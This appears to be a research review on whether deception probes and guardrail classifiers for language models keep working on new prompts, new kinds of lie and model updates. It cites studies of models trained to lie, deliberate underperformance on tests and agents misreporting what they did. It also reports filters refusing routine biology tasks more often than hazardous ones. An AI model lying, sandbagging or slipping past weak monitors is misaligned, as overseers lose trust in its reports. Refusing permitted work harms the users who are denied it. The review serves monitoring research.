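| Deception | Role-play instead of instructed lies | 1.000 to 0.706 | Not measured, to 7.8% |

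The sycophancy probe faced the mildest change, a new topic in the same format. It kept most of its AUROC but lost more than three quarters of its recall. The recall figure is rough because only five of the 500 harmless examples can score above the threshold. Bajwa and Poesio also set a separate 1% threshold for each test set. A deployed probe has a fixed threshold, so its results could be worse. The familiar deception set had too few honest examples to measure a 1% false positive rate.

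A probe's success on a new dataset depends largely on how similar the dataset's format is to that of the training data. The same deception probe scored 0.974 on another deception set, called AI Liar, where the honest and deceptive examples have identical replies and differ only in the instructions before them, as in the training data. In the role-play set, the replies themselves differ.

Developers could train a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that matching probes to types of deception raised AUROC by 0.108 on average. On one dataset, AUROC rose from 0.374, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.697. But matching only works for types of deception that the developer has thought of, and 0.697 is still a weak result.

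Lies that come from training are a further step away. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. One of their detectors is a well-known probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Another asks the model "did you lie?" and reads the activations at its answer. They trained each probe afresh for every model, so outdated probes can't explain the results:

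| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted to trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 to 0.65 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The models were lying about new subjects and had also been trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by putting the secret about the user's gender in the instructions of a model that hadn't been trained to lie. The Apollo probe was still near chance, so the new style of lie was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from the training. A developer would need to repair the two probes in different ways, which isn't clear from the overall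 scores alone.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports similar recall on trained-in lies. Three methods of catching models that lied about a hidden goal had median recalls between 39% and 43% at a 2% false positive rate. One of the three methods was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully.

### Text that the model did not write

Many deception probes are trained on off-policy text, which is text that the monitored model did not write. Bajwa and Poesio use only prewritten replies as deception data, for both training and testing. Their results therefore show how Llama's activations differ when it processes a deceptive reply written by someone else, and these differences may not be the same when Llama generates a lie itself.

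Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, give two reasons to expect prewritten lies to differ from a model's own lies. A model that is lying has to choose the false answer, whereas a model fed a prewritten lie only processes it. Prewritten replies may also differ in style, and the ones they had were unusually short. To get closer to real use, they had the model write a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt and used another model to check the pair, which worked for about 90% of prompts. Even these lies aren't fully natural, because the model was prompted to write them.

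In the same study, researchers trained lie detectors on one dataset and used them on another. They kept recall fixed, so the drop in performance appeared as more false alarms, in some cases too many for practical use.

A probe can sometimes work well on text by a different model. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes that read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processes records of Gemini acting as an agent. They detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. Recall was 56.8% at a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. GLM had no access to Gemini's internal state, so these probes must rely on signs in the text. They would be little help in detecting a lie that leaves no such signs, which is where reading the liar's own activations should matter most.

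Training on a model's own lies is not enough to make a lie detector general, which suggests that off-policy text is not the main reason detectors transfer badly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 examples from 12 situations that lead models to lie, and fine-tuned the models themselves as detectors instead of training probes. On kinds of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On kinds left out of training, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what the models achieved without fine-tuning. Training on the model's own words may still help within one kind of lie.

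### Failed transfer or wrong labels

A low score on new lies can also mean that the labels are wrong. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and researchers can't observe beliefs directly. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might now believe that it is green, or might repeat the phrase automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models believed otherwise when they made false statements.

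For their own models, the researchers kept only replies where the written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. This filter favours detectors that read the reasoning. One such detector, a language model, scored 0.82, partly because the selected lies were visible there. The researchers also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates the user's sentence into French. The better of their two base models followed the hidden belief in 78% of such cases.

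Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. They also compared GPT-5 with a human annotator on ten or fewer examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

It is possible to calculate how much damage random label errors could do. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong in each class, even a perfect detector can reach an AUROC of only

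$$(1-e)^2 + e(1-e) = 1 - e$$

The first term covers pairs where both labels are right. The second covers pairs with one wrong label, which are really two lies or two honest replies, so the detector gets half of them right by chance. With 25% of labels wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.75, so one that scores 0.72 might be nearly perfect.

To find out whether labels are the problem, a developer can train a second probe on the new data and score it by cross-validation. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran this comparison with a probe trained on role-play:

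| New data | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Report that conceals insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denial of insider trading when questioned | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance on a test | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Both columns use the same labels, so if random label errors had limited the first probe to 0.706, the second could not have reached 0.936. Most of the loss in the top and bottom rows therefore comes from a failure to transfer.

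The activations also contained a more general signal that the first probe did not use. Yoo and Skapars restricted training to between 8 and 15 directions in activation space, which they chose using labelled examples from the new data. They still trained the weights on role-play data alone, and the probe's scores came close to those in the second column. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, without seeing the new data, the insider-trading report score rose to 0.881 but the underperformance score rose only to 0.662.

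This comparison can't detect systematic labelling errors. If a dataset labels every role-play as a lie, a probe trained on it can learn to recognise role-play and score 0.95. Only a person who reads a sample of the examples will notice the error. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some of their detectors learned this kind of surface pattern.

Comparing results with other people's on the same data is also a useful check. Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on role-play with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so bad labels can't explain Bajwa and Poesio's 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their score was lower because they used a smaller model. For high-stakes situations, though, the study whose probe they copied found that size made only a small difference: the probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion. On the real conversations, that study's large-model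 probe scored about 0.96 and Bajwa and Poesio's scored 0.755, so some other difference in the set-up probably matters more than model size.

Published baselines can also be wrong. Apollo's researchers reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. With that corrected, recall was 73.2%. Anyone who measured shrinkage from the original figure would have counted this error as part of the drop in recall.

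### A changed host model

A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so an update to that model can break it even if the users and their prompts stay the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by training a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), then adding small random changes to imitate an update. According to the paper, a rotation of about one degree reduced the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier made most of its errors with high confidence, so ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the failure.

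The paper's own equations give a much larger rotation than one degree. They scale every embedding to length 1 and then add noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$ to each coordinate separately. With $d$ coordinates, the total length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In a space with so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle of rotation is

$$\theta \approx \arctan(\sigma\sqrt{d})$$

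The smaller of the two models has 896 coordinates. The noise then has length 0.02 × 29.9 = 0.60, more than half as long as the embedding itself, and turns it by 31 degrees:

| $\sigma$ per coordinate | Length of the noise | Rotation | Reported effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 0.02 | 1° | Not tested |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 17° | Falls by less than 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 31° | Near chance |
| 0.028 | 0.84 | 40° | 0.50 |

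Taken at face value, the results show a classifier that still works after a rotation of nearly 17 degrees, which is close to the opposite of the headline claim. The paper's appendix gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, calculated by summing the noise over all 896 coordinates, and that ratio corresponds to 31 degrees.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding one fixed vector of length $\sigma$ to every embedding. At $\sigma = 0.02$ this really is a rotation of about one degree. But a linear classifier's score for each text then changes by the same amount:

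$$w \cdot (z + \sigma v) + b = (w \cdot z + b) + \sigma\, w \cdot v$$

The order of the texts stays the same apart from a tiny effect of rescaling, so the AUROC should hardly change. The paper still reports the same collapse for this kind of drift. Its equations can't produce that result, so the code probably doesn't match them.

The study did not test a real model update, and it lists the size of drift in real updates as an open question. Its other claim, that instruction tuning makes toxic text about 20% harder to separate, comes from comparing a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. Its advice to retest a classifier after every update is still sensible.

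Hollinsworth and colleagues come closer to a real update, because they fine-tuned Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. They applied the old probe to the original model's activations as it processed the new model's replies, rather than to the new model's own activations. When they retrained the probe on the new model's activations, the measured rate of undetected lies stayed within the normal variation between runs. So fine-tuning had not removed the information the probe needed, though the researchers had deliberately kept the new model close to the original. Keeping the old model to process the new model's replies is a safe option for a developer, but it gives up the low compute use that makes probes attractive.

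A direct test of an update needs only a labelled set of prompts and the old probe:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and the new model and store both sets of activations.
2. Score both sets with the old probe at the old threshold. Record AUROC, recall and the false positive rate.
3. Retrain the probe on the new model's activations and score it by cross-validation with whole families of prompts held out.

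If the AUROC holds but recall or the false positive rate changes, the scores have shifted and the developer needs to reset the threshold. If the AUROC falls and a retrained probe does well, the developer should replace the old probe. If the retrained probe also does badly, the new model may no longer represent the behaviour in a form this type of probe can detect. If the new model's activations have a different number of dimensions, the developer has to retrain the probe.

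A probe retrained after a model update may not score the same as the old one. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate "did you lie?" probe for each of 31 models, using the same method and kind of data. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 on MiniMax-M2 and 0.84 on the later MiniMax-M2.7. Accuracy rose by 10 points in this case, but another update could equally lower it by as much.

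## Testing guardrail models on newly written prompts

A guardrail model takes ordinary text as input, so a tester can write new prompts, run them through the guardrail and count its mistakes without access to any activations. New prompts also avoid contamination, which can be severe. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data included 899 of the 900 items in a public benchmark.

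A good design also makes sure that a lower score doesn't simply reflect harder prompts, fewer harmless requests or a different idea of harm.

### Building a fresh set

1. List the kinds of harm that the guardrail's policy forbids and decide how many prompts to write for each.
2. Recruit several authors who know the policy but haven't seen the guardrail's training data or its errors.
3. Have them write a harmless twin for each harmful prompt, with the same subject, length and vocabulary.
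4. Have at least two other people label every prompt without knowing what its author intended. Record how often they disagree, and settle or drop those prompts.
5. Mix the new prompts with a random sample of the old ones, and have people rate the difficulty of each without knowing which set it came from. Choose new prompts so that the two sets have a similar spread of ratings.
6. Run both sets through the guardrail on the same day, with the same instructions and threshold.
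7. Report recall and the false positive rate separately for each set, with the number of prompts behind them.

People who know the guardrail's errors tend to write prompts that it gets wrong. Testing on their prompts shows how easily an informed person can find failures, but it overestimates how often the guardrail will fail on ordinary new prompts. If the people who wrote the training prompts also write the test prompts, the test will underestimate the failure rate, because their new prompts will resemble their old ones.

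*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) followed much of this procedure to test how language models handle biology requests. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144, many of which come close to a dangerous subject. The harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a classifier could partly separate them by style. *RefusalBench* (2026) avoids this weakness by using matched sets of three biology prompts, which share the same task wording and differ only in the biological target and its risk class.

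Several people need to rate the difficulty of each prompt in step 5 to reduce noise in the ratings. Selecting images by noisy ratings made the rebuilt ImageNet test harder than its makers intended.

Step 6 matters because companies change their safeguards without renaming the model. Marshall and colleagues reran the same prompts on four models only weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. A tester who compared a May score on old prompts with a July score on new ones could have mistaken any of these changes for an effect of the prompts.

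Changing a guardrail's instructions can affect its accuracy nearly as much as testing it on new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested seven versions of the instructions on the same prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

If recall is near 80%, about 250 harmful prompts are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 700 are enough to estimate it to within 3. Rewordings of the same request don't count separately toward these totals.

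### Young's public and new prompts

Young tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts, and reports separate scores for the two sets for nine of the models. All nine were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice where new kinds of attack are expected.

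Accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing results on the public and new prompt sets because the sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. A guardrail that passes every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points with no change in its behavior. A guardrail that flags every prompt would gain the same number of points.

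(The paper's list of sources adds up to 610 harmless prompts, although it gives the total as 510. The lower number is consistent with the rest of the paper, because 510 harmless and 935 harmful prompts make 1,445, the size of the whole test.)

Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but the published figures are enough to estimate it. For LlamaGuard-3-8B the steps are:

1. It was right on 24.8% of the 145 new prompts, which is 36.
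2. It passed 97.3% of harmless prompts overall, so it probably passed all ten of the new ones. That leaves 26 correct answers on the 135 new harmful prompts, a recall of 19%.
3. It caught 21.8% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 204.
4. So it caught 204 − 26 = 178 of the 800 public harmful prompts, a recall of 22%.

Its 26-point fall in accuracy therefore corresponds to a fall of about 3 points in recall. The same calculation for all nine guardrails gives:

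| Guardrail | Accuracy, public to new | Approximate recall, public to new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 91% to 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% to 41.5% | 85% to 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 83% to 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% to 27.6% | 49% to 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% to 24.1% | 49% to 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% to 51.0% | 59% to 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 34% to 24% |
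| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 50% to 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 22% to 19% |

The only assumption is how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guardrail classified correctly, and it makes little difference. Depending on that number, Qwen3Guard's recall fell by 53 to 62 points, and LlamaGuard-3-8B's recall changed by between −3 and +6 points.

Qwen3Guard therefore did lose about 60 points on the new prompts, while LlamaGuard-3-8B did poorly on both sets. Choosing the guardrail whose score fell least would favour models that scored poorly to begin with. LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the highest recall on new prompts, but they passed only about 65% of harmless prompts.

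Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B identified 49.9% of harmful prompts, but Young reports that it let only 12.5% through. The remaining 38% or so apparently got answers that the scoring software couldn't read as a verdict. An operator who blocked every prompt with an unreadable answer would catch far more than half of the harmful prompts, but would also wrongly refuse more harmless ones. In some of these answers, the guardrail did something worse and responded to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. This happened in 11.1% of cases, and in 13.6% for Nemotron-Safety-8B.

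### What the 60 points can and can't tell a user

Qwen3Guard's fall is too large to be due to chance. It caught about 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 38%. LlamaGuard-3-8B's change of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Differences in difficulty are a more serious concern. Young made the new prompts less explicit than the public ones and acknowledges a possible bias towards kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed. The public datasets also vary greatly in difficulty. The average error rate across all the guardrails was between 9% and 28% on the categories of one dataset and 57% on another. Switching from the first dataset to the second would therefore lower measured accuracy substantially, even without newly written prompts.

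Some labels are also debatable. One prompt in the new set asks which household chemicals people should never mix, in a category that Young expected guardrails to refuse. In another category, a bereaved customer asks for a late refund. A guardrail that passes these prompts may be applying its own policy correctly. Excluding the category with the chemicals question would raise Qwen3Guard's recall to 32% at most, but the published examples aren't enough to work out the full effect of such labels.

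The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the set has so few harmless prompts, a kappa of 0.89 means the labellers disagreed on only about two of the 145. They agreed on what counts as harmful, but the guardrails' developers may have defined it differently.

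Young suspects contamination but says the study can't prove it, since a difference in style or difficulty could produce the same gap. The 60-point drop is best treated as Qwen3Guard's loss on deliberately difficult prompts, and would be too large as a standard discount for ordinary new traffic.

The study also can't show whether wrongful refusals increase on new data, because it has only ten new harmless prompts. Even if a guardrail allowed all ten, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 26%.

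### Overfitting to a policy

Many guardrails receive a written policy along with each prompt, so in principle a company can change the rules without retraining the model. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested whether this works. They compared recall on Aegis 2.0, whose general safety rules resemble those the guardrails trained on, with recall on financial prompts under rules written for banks and similar firms. They ran the same test on the general-purpose models from which developers had built the guardrails:

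| Guardrail | Its recall, familiar to financial rules | Recall of the general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 66% to 55% | 90% to 83% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82% to 48% | 92% to 72% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 81% to 63% | 90% to 79% |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 90% to 74% | 82% to 80% |

(The table leaves out a fifth pair because its general-purpose model flagged nearly everything.)

The general-purpose models had no special training on the familiar rules, so their losses of 2 to 20 points give a rough measure of how much harder the financial prompts are. The guardrails lost 4 to 14 points more than their counterparts, probably because they overfit to the training policy. The general-purpose models had higher recall on the financial prompts, and about the same share of their flags were correct, so they weren't flagging indiscriminately.

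Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Gemma model on Aegis 2.0, which shows the effect of the training more directly. The model's F1 score on Aegis, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), rose from 0.82 to 0.87. But its recall on the financial prompts fell from 72% to 61%, and its F1 score for naming the financial rule that a prompt broke fell from 0.19 to 0.01.

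The models made the most errors under the rules that least resembled the policy they were trained on. On average, they missed 57% of prompts that broke a rule on financial impartiality but only 11% of prompts that could cause embarrassing headlines, a category that overlaps with the general rules. The impartiality rule also caused the most false alarms, so an unfamiliar rule can increase both kinds of error.

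A new policy doesn't always lower the share of harmful prompts a model catches. Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 66% in Aegis, 68% in a set based on medical ethics and 61% in one based on laws and company policies.

To reduce the overfitting, Liu and colleagues varied the policy during training. They deleted categories at random and had another model rewrite some rules so that permitted prompts became forbidden, which meant the guardrail had to use the rules to get the right answer. This raised the small Gemma model's recall on the financial prompts from 61% to 81% but lowered its precision from 97% to 80%. Its recall on another set of harmful prompts fell from 64% to 57%.

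Adding more policies to the training data seems to help less. In *UniGuard*, training on one benchmark's policies raised the score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26 but produced only minor gains on two others. A company that writes its own rules therefore needs to test the guardrail on prompts written for those rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) can help identify where a guardrail fails such a test, because it separately measures whether the guardrail applies single rules correctly, handles rules that depend on one another and adapts to an unfamiliar framework.

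### New topics from a familiar source

A new topic can cost much less than a new policy if the prompts come from the same source. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained one version of a small guardrail on a public dataset called WildGuardMix, and another after removing four randomly chosen topics. They then tested both on those topics:

| Topic | F1, topic included in training | F1, topic left out |
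|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores hardly changed, but the copyright score fell. The test sets appear to contain only harmful prompts. If so, the copyright scores correspond to catching 24 and then 14 of 31 prompts, a drop in recall from 77% to 45%. Copyright may be the exception because a request to reproduce a protected text sounds quite unlike a request for help with violence or fraud.

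Anyone whose prompts will come from a different source shouldn't expect losses this small. On the WildGuardMix test set, the larger version of the guardrail had an F1 score of 87.7 after training on WildGuardMix, 79.0 after training on Aegis 2.0 and 67.5 after training on a third dataset. Training on a different source lowered the F1 score by 9 to 20 points, even though most of the topics were probably familiar.

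### Wrongful refusal of harmless prompts

A guardrail that has learned to react to alarming words can score well on ordinary test data and still flag many harmless requests. XSTest, a public benchmark, checks for this with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. Islam and Surdeanu found that their mid-sized guardrail wrongly flagged 40% of these prompts after training on Aegis 2.0 but only 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix. The Aegis-trained version had an F1 score of 86.6 on Aegis's own test set, so that test did not reveal the problem. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a similarly low rate of 4.8% on XSTest for another guardrail, apparently also trained on WildGuardMix.

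A classifier can have a low false-positive rate on one kind of harmless prompt and a high rate on another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a probe whose threshold was chosen using harmless prompts that sound alarming. The probe then flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the model itself refused only 4%. A new test set therefore needs several kinds of harmless prompt, including everyday requests and prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

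A guardrail can be too permissive on one test set and too strict on another. ShieldGemma-9B passed 96% of Young's harmless prompts but missed most of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guardrails on another benchmark, reports that the ShieldGemma models refused far too much and missed comparatively little. Both the prompts and the set-ups differed, so a guardrail described in a publication as "strict" or "permissive" may not behave that way in another user's system.

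### New requests in biology

Biology is a demanding test because legitimate research and dangerous work share much of their vocabulary. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts write 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The researchers tested 16 systems, each combining a language model with the software that lets it act as an agent. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

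Systems that refused more of one kind of request also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the safeguards react to the wording of a request and depend little on its biology. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model began to reason. For example, the filter around GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model refused another 4%.

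Companies may reasonably choose different levels of caution, so Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task. But caution can't justify refusing published research more often than hazardous work. The researchers also restrict access to nearly all of the tasks, which helps keep them unfamiliar to the systems being tested.

The companies' filters are closed to outsiders, so LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six open guardrails instead, on 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones. LatchBio, which helped create the benchmark, ran each task three times and took the majority verdict. Llama Guard 4 had the highest detection rate, flagging 76% of the hazardous tasks, but it also flagged 55% of the routine ones, so its advantage over flagging tasks at random is about 21 points. With so few tasks,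 chance could produce an advantage nearly that large. Nemotron flagged only 12% of the routine tasks, but also only 9% of the hazardous ones.

Mistral's Shieldstral gives each prompt a score and lets the user choose the threshold. Its AUROC was 0.41, which means it usually scored a legitimate task as more dangerous than a threat, so no threshold would have separated the two well.

The guardrails also often gave the wrong reasons for flagging prompts. Llama Guard 4 used its weapons category 34 times on legitimate tasks and only three times on threats. It labeled most of the threats it caught "code interpreter abuse", perhaps because the prompts contained scripts or data files. It may miss such threats in another format, so testers should check the stated reasons before relying on the recall.

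The test was unusually hard for these guardrails. Experts had designed the tasks for agents that can analyse files with tools, but the guardrails had to read the raw data as text. Four of the six also used their own general policies rather than one written for biology. The results are relevant to a company that plans to put such a guardrail in front of a research tool, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle ordinary questions about biology.

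Marshall and colleagues tested direct questions instead, and wrongful refusal was much rarer. Most of their 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the models that refused dangerous requests most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and 24% of the harmless ones, mostly those close to the boundary between the two. Stricter safeguards don't have to cause this many wrongful refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous requests rose by 28 percentage points between the two runs, while its answer rate on harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points.

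## Checking the alarm threshold against rare harm

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. In the biology test by Marshall and colleagues, for example, 73% of the prompts were ones that a model should refuse. If only one real conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that does well on such a test can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Its recall and false positive rate also apply only to the alarm threshold that the developer chose using old scores.

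### A hundred harmful conversations in a million

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month, of which 100 are harmful. The developer of its classifier reports 95% recall at a 0.5% false positive rate. On live traffic, the classifier turns out to have 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate:

| | As reported | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 30 |
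| Harmless conversations flagged | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.9% | 0.35% |

Even with the reported performance, only one alarm in 54 would flag a harmful conversation, and in use only one in 287 does. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, reviewers spend about 670 hours a month, rather than the 170 implied by the reported performance, and find fewer harmful conversations.

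The same result follows from a short formula:

$$\frac{\text{right alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{harmful conversations}}{\text{harmless conversations}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

The last fraction falls from 190 to 35. Most of the drop comes from the higher false positive rate, which divides the fraction by four. Lower recall reduces it by only about a quarter.

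### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

AUROC measures ranking, which is how reliably a classifier scores harmful conversations above harmless ones. Calibration is whether the scores are correct as probabilities. For example, about 20 of every 100 conversations with a score of 20% should be harmful. The operating point is the recall and false positive rate at the threshold in use.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee either of the others. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict heart disease and stroke, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20% risk, one selects 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, and the other selects 206 because it overestimates the risk.

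The chatbot's classifier could fail in several ways. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless conversations each follow a normal curve with the same spread, and the threshold stays where it is:

| Change in the scores | AUROC | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 95 | 5,000 |
| All rise | 0.999 | 98 | 20,000 |
| All fall | 0.999 | 70 | 110 |
| Harmful scores fall, harmless scores rise | 0.966 | 70 | 20,000 |

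When all the scores shift by the same amount, recall and the false positive rate rise or fall together, and a new threshold undoes the change. In the bottom row, the two groups of scores have moved closer to each other, so the ranking is worse as well. Most readers would still consider an AUROC of 0.966 excellent.

AUROC is insensitive to this because it equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to that average, so a classifier could catch nothing at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

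*AgentDecept* (October 2026) gives a real example. Its researchers had AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning an online order, and compared what the agents reported with what they had done. As noted earlier, their probe for false reports combined a high AUROC (0.979) with a recall that depended heavily on the threshold:

| False positive rate per turn | False reports caught, of 37 | Recall | Honest runs with a false alarm, if turns are independent |
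|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 100% | 56% |
| 2% | 21 | 56.8% | 28% |
| 1% | 7 | 18.9% | 15% |

The recall figures are rough because there are only 37 false reports. The 95% confidence intervals are about 41% to 71% for the middle row and 9% to 34% for the bottom row.

The last column is calculated from the average run length of 16 turns. It matters because the researchers counted recall per run but false positives per turn. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the real shares lower. But a company that reviews whole conversations needs a false positive rate per conversation, and that could be much higher than a per-turn rate of 2%.

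### How far thresholds drift

Tests on real model updates show how far the scores can move. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate. They then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated version of the model. In 18 tests, no AUROC changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in another. Two updates to Mistral-7B had the largest effects:

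| Update | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 1.0% to 15.1% |
| Chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 73.8% to 36.5% | Down by more than 90% |

A company would quickly notice the first failure because it would produce about 150,000 false alarms in a million conversations. The second failure is more dangerous because it makes alarms rarer, which could look like an improvement.

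Updates to base models moved the threshold this far in eight of nine tests, and updates that mostly started from chat models did so in three of nine. The two groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

Shire and Kim also used probes on many layers to compare ways of detecting the problem. A rule based on AUROC caught only 2% of the cases where the false positive rate had doubled or halved. Comparing how many stored harmless prompts scored above the threshold before and after the update caught 94% of them and gave a false warning in 11% of the other cases. This comparison takes minutes and needs no new labels.

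A change of users can have the same effect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one jailbreak detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. Because they set each threshold on only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 27%.

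Small errors in the threshold can also change recall a lot. For one kind of attack in the same study, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

### How many harmless examples a low rate requires

A test that raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless examples shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about $3/n$. To measure the rate rather than put a ceiling on it, a developer has to see a fair number of false alarms. The relative error depends on that number, so rarer alarms require larger samples:

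| False positive rate | Examples to rule out a higher rate, if no alarms occur | Examples to measure it within half its value | Examples to measure it within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 3,100 | 19,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |

For the chatbot, measuring 0.5% to within a fifth means knowing that there will be between 4,000 and 6,000 false alarms a month.

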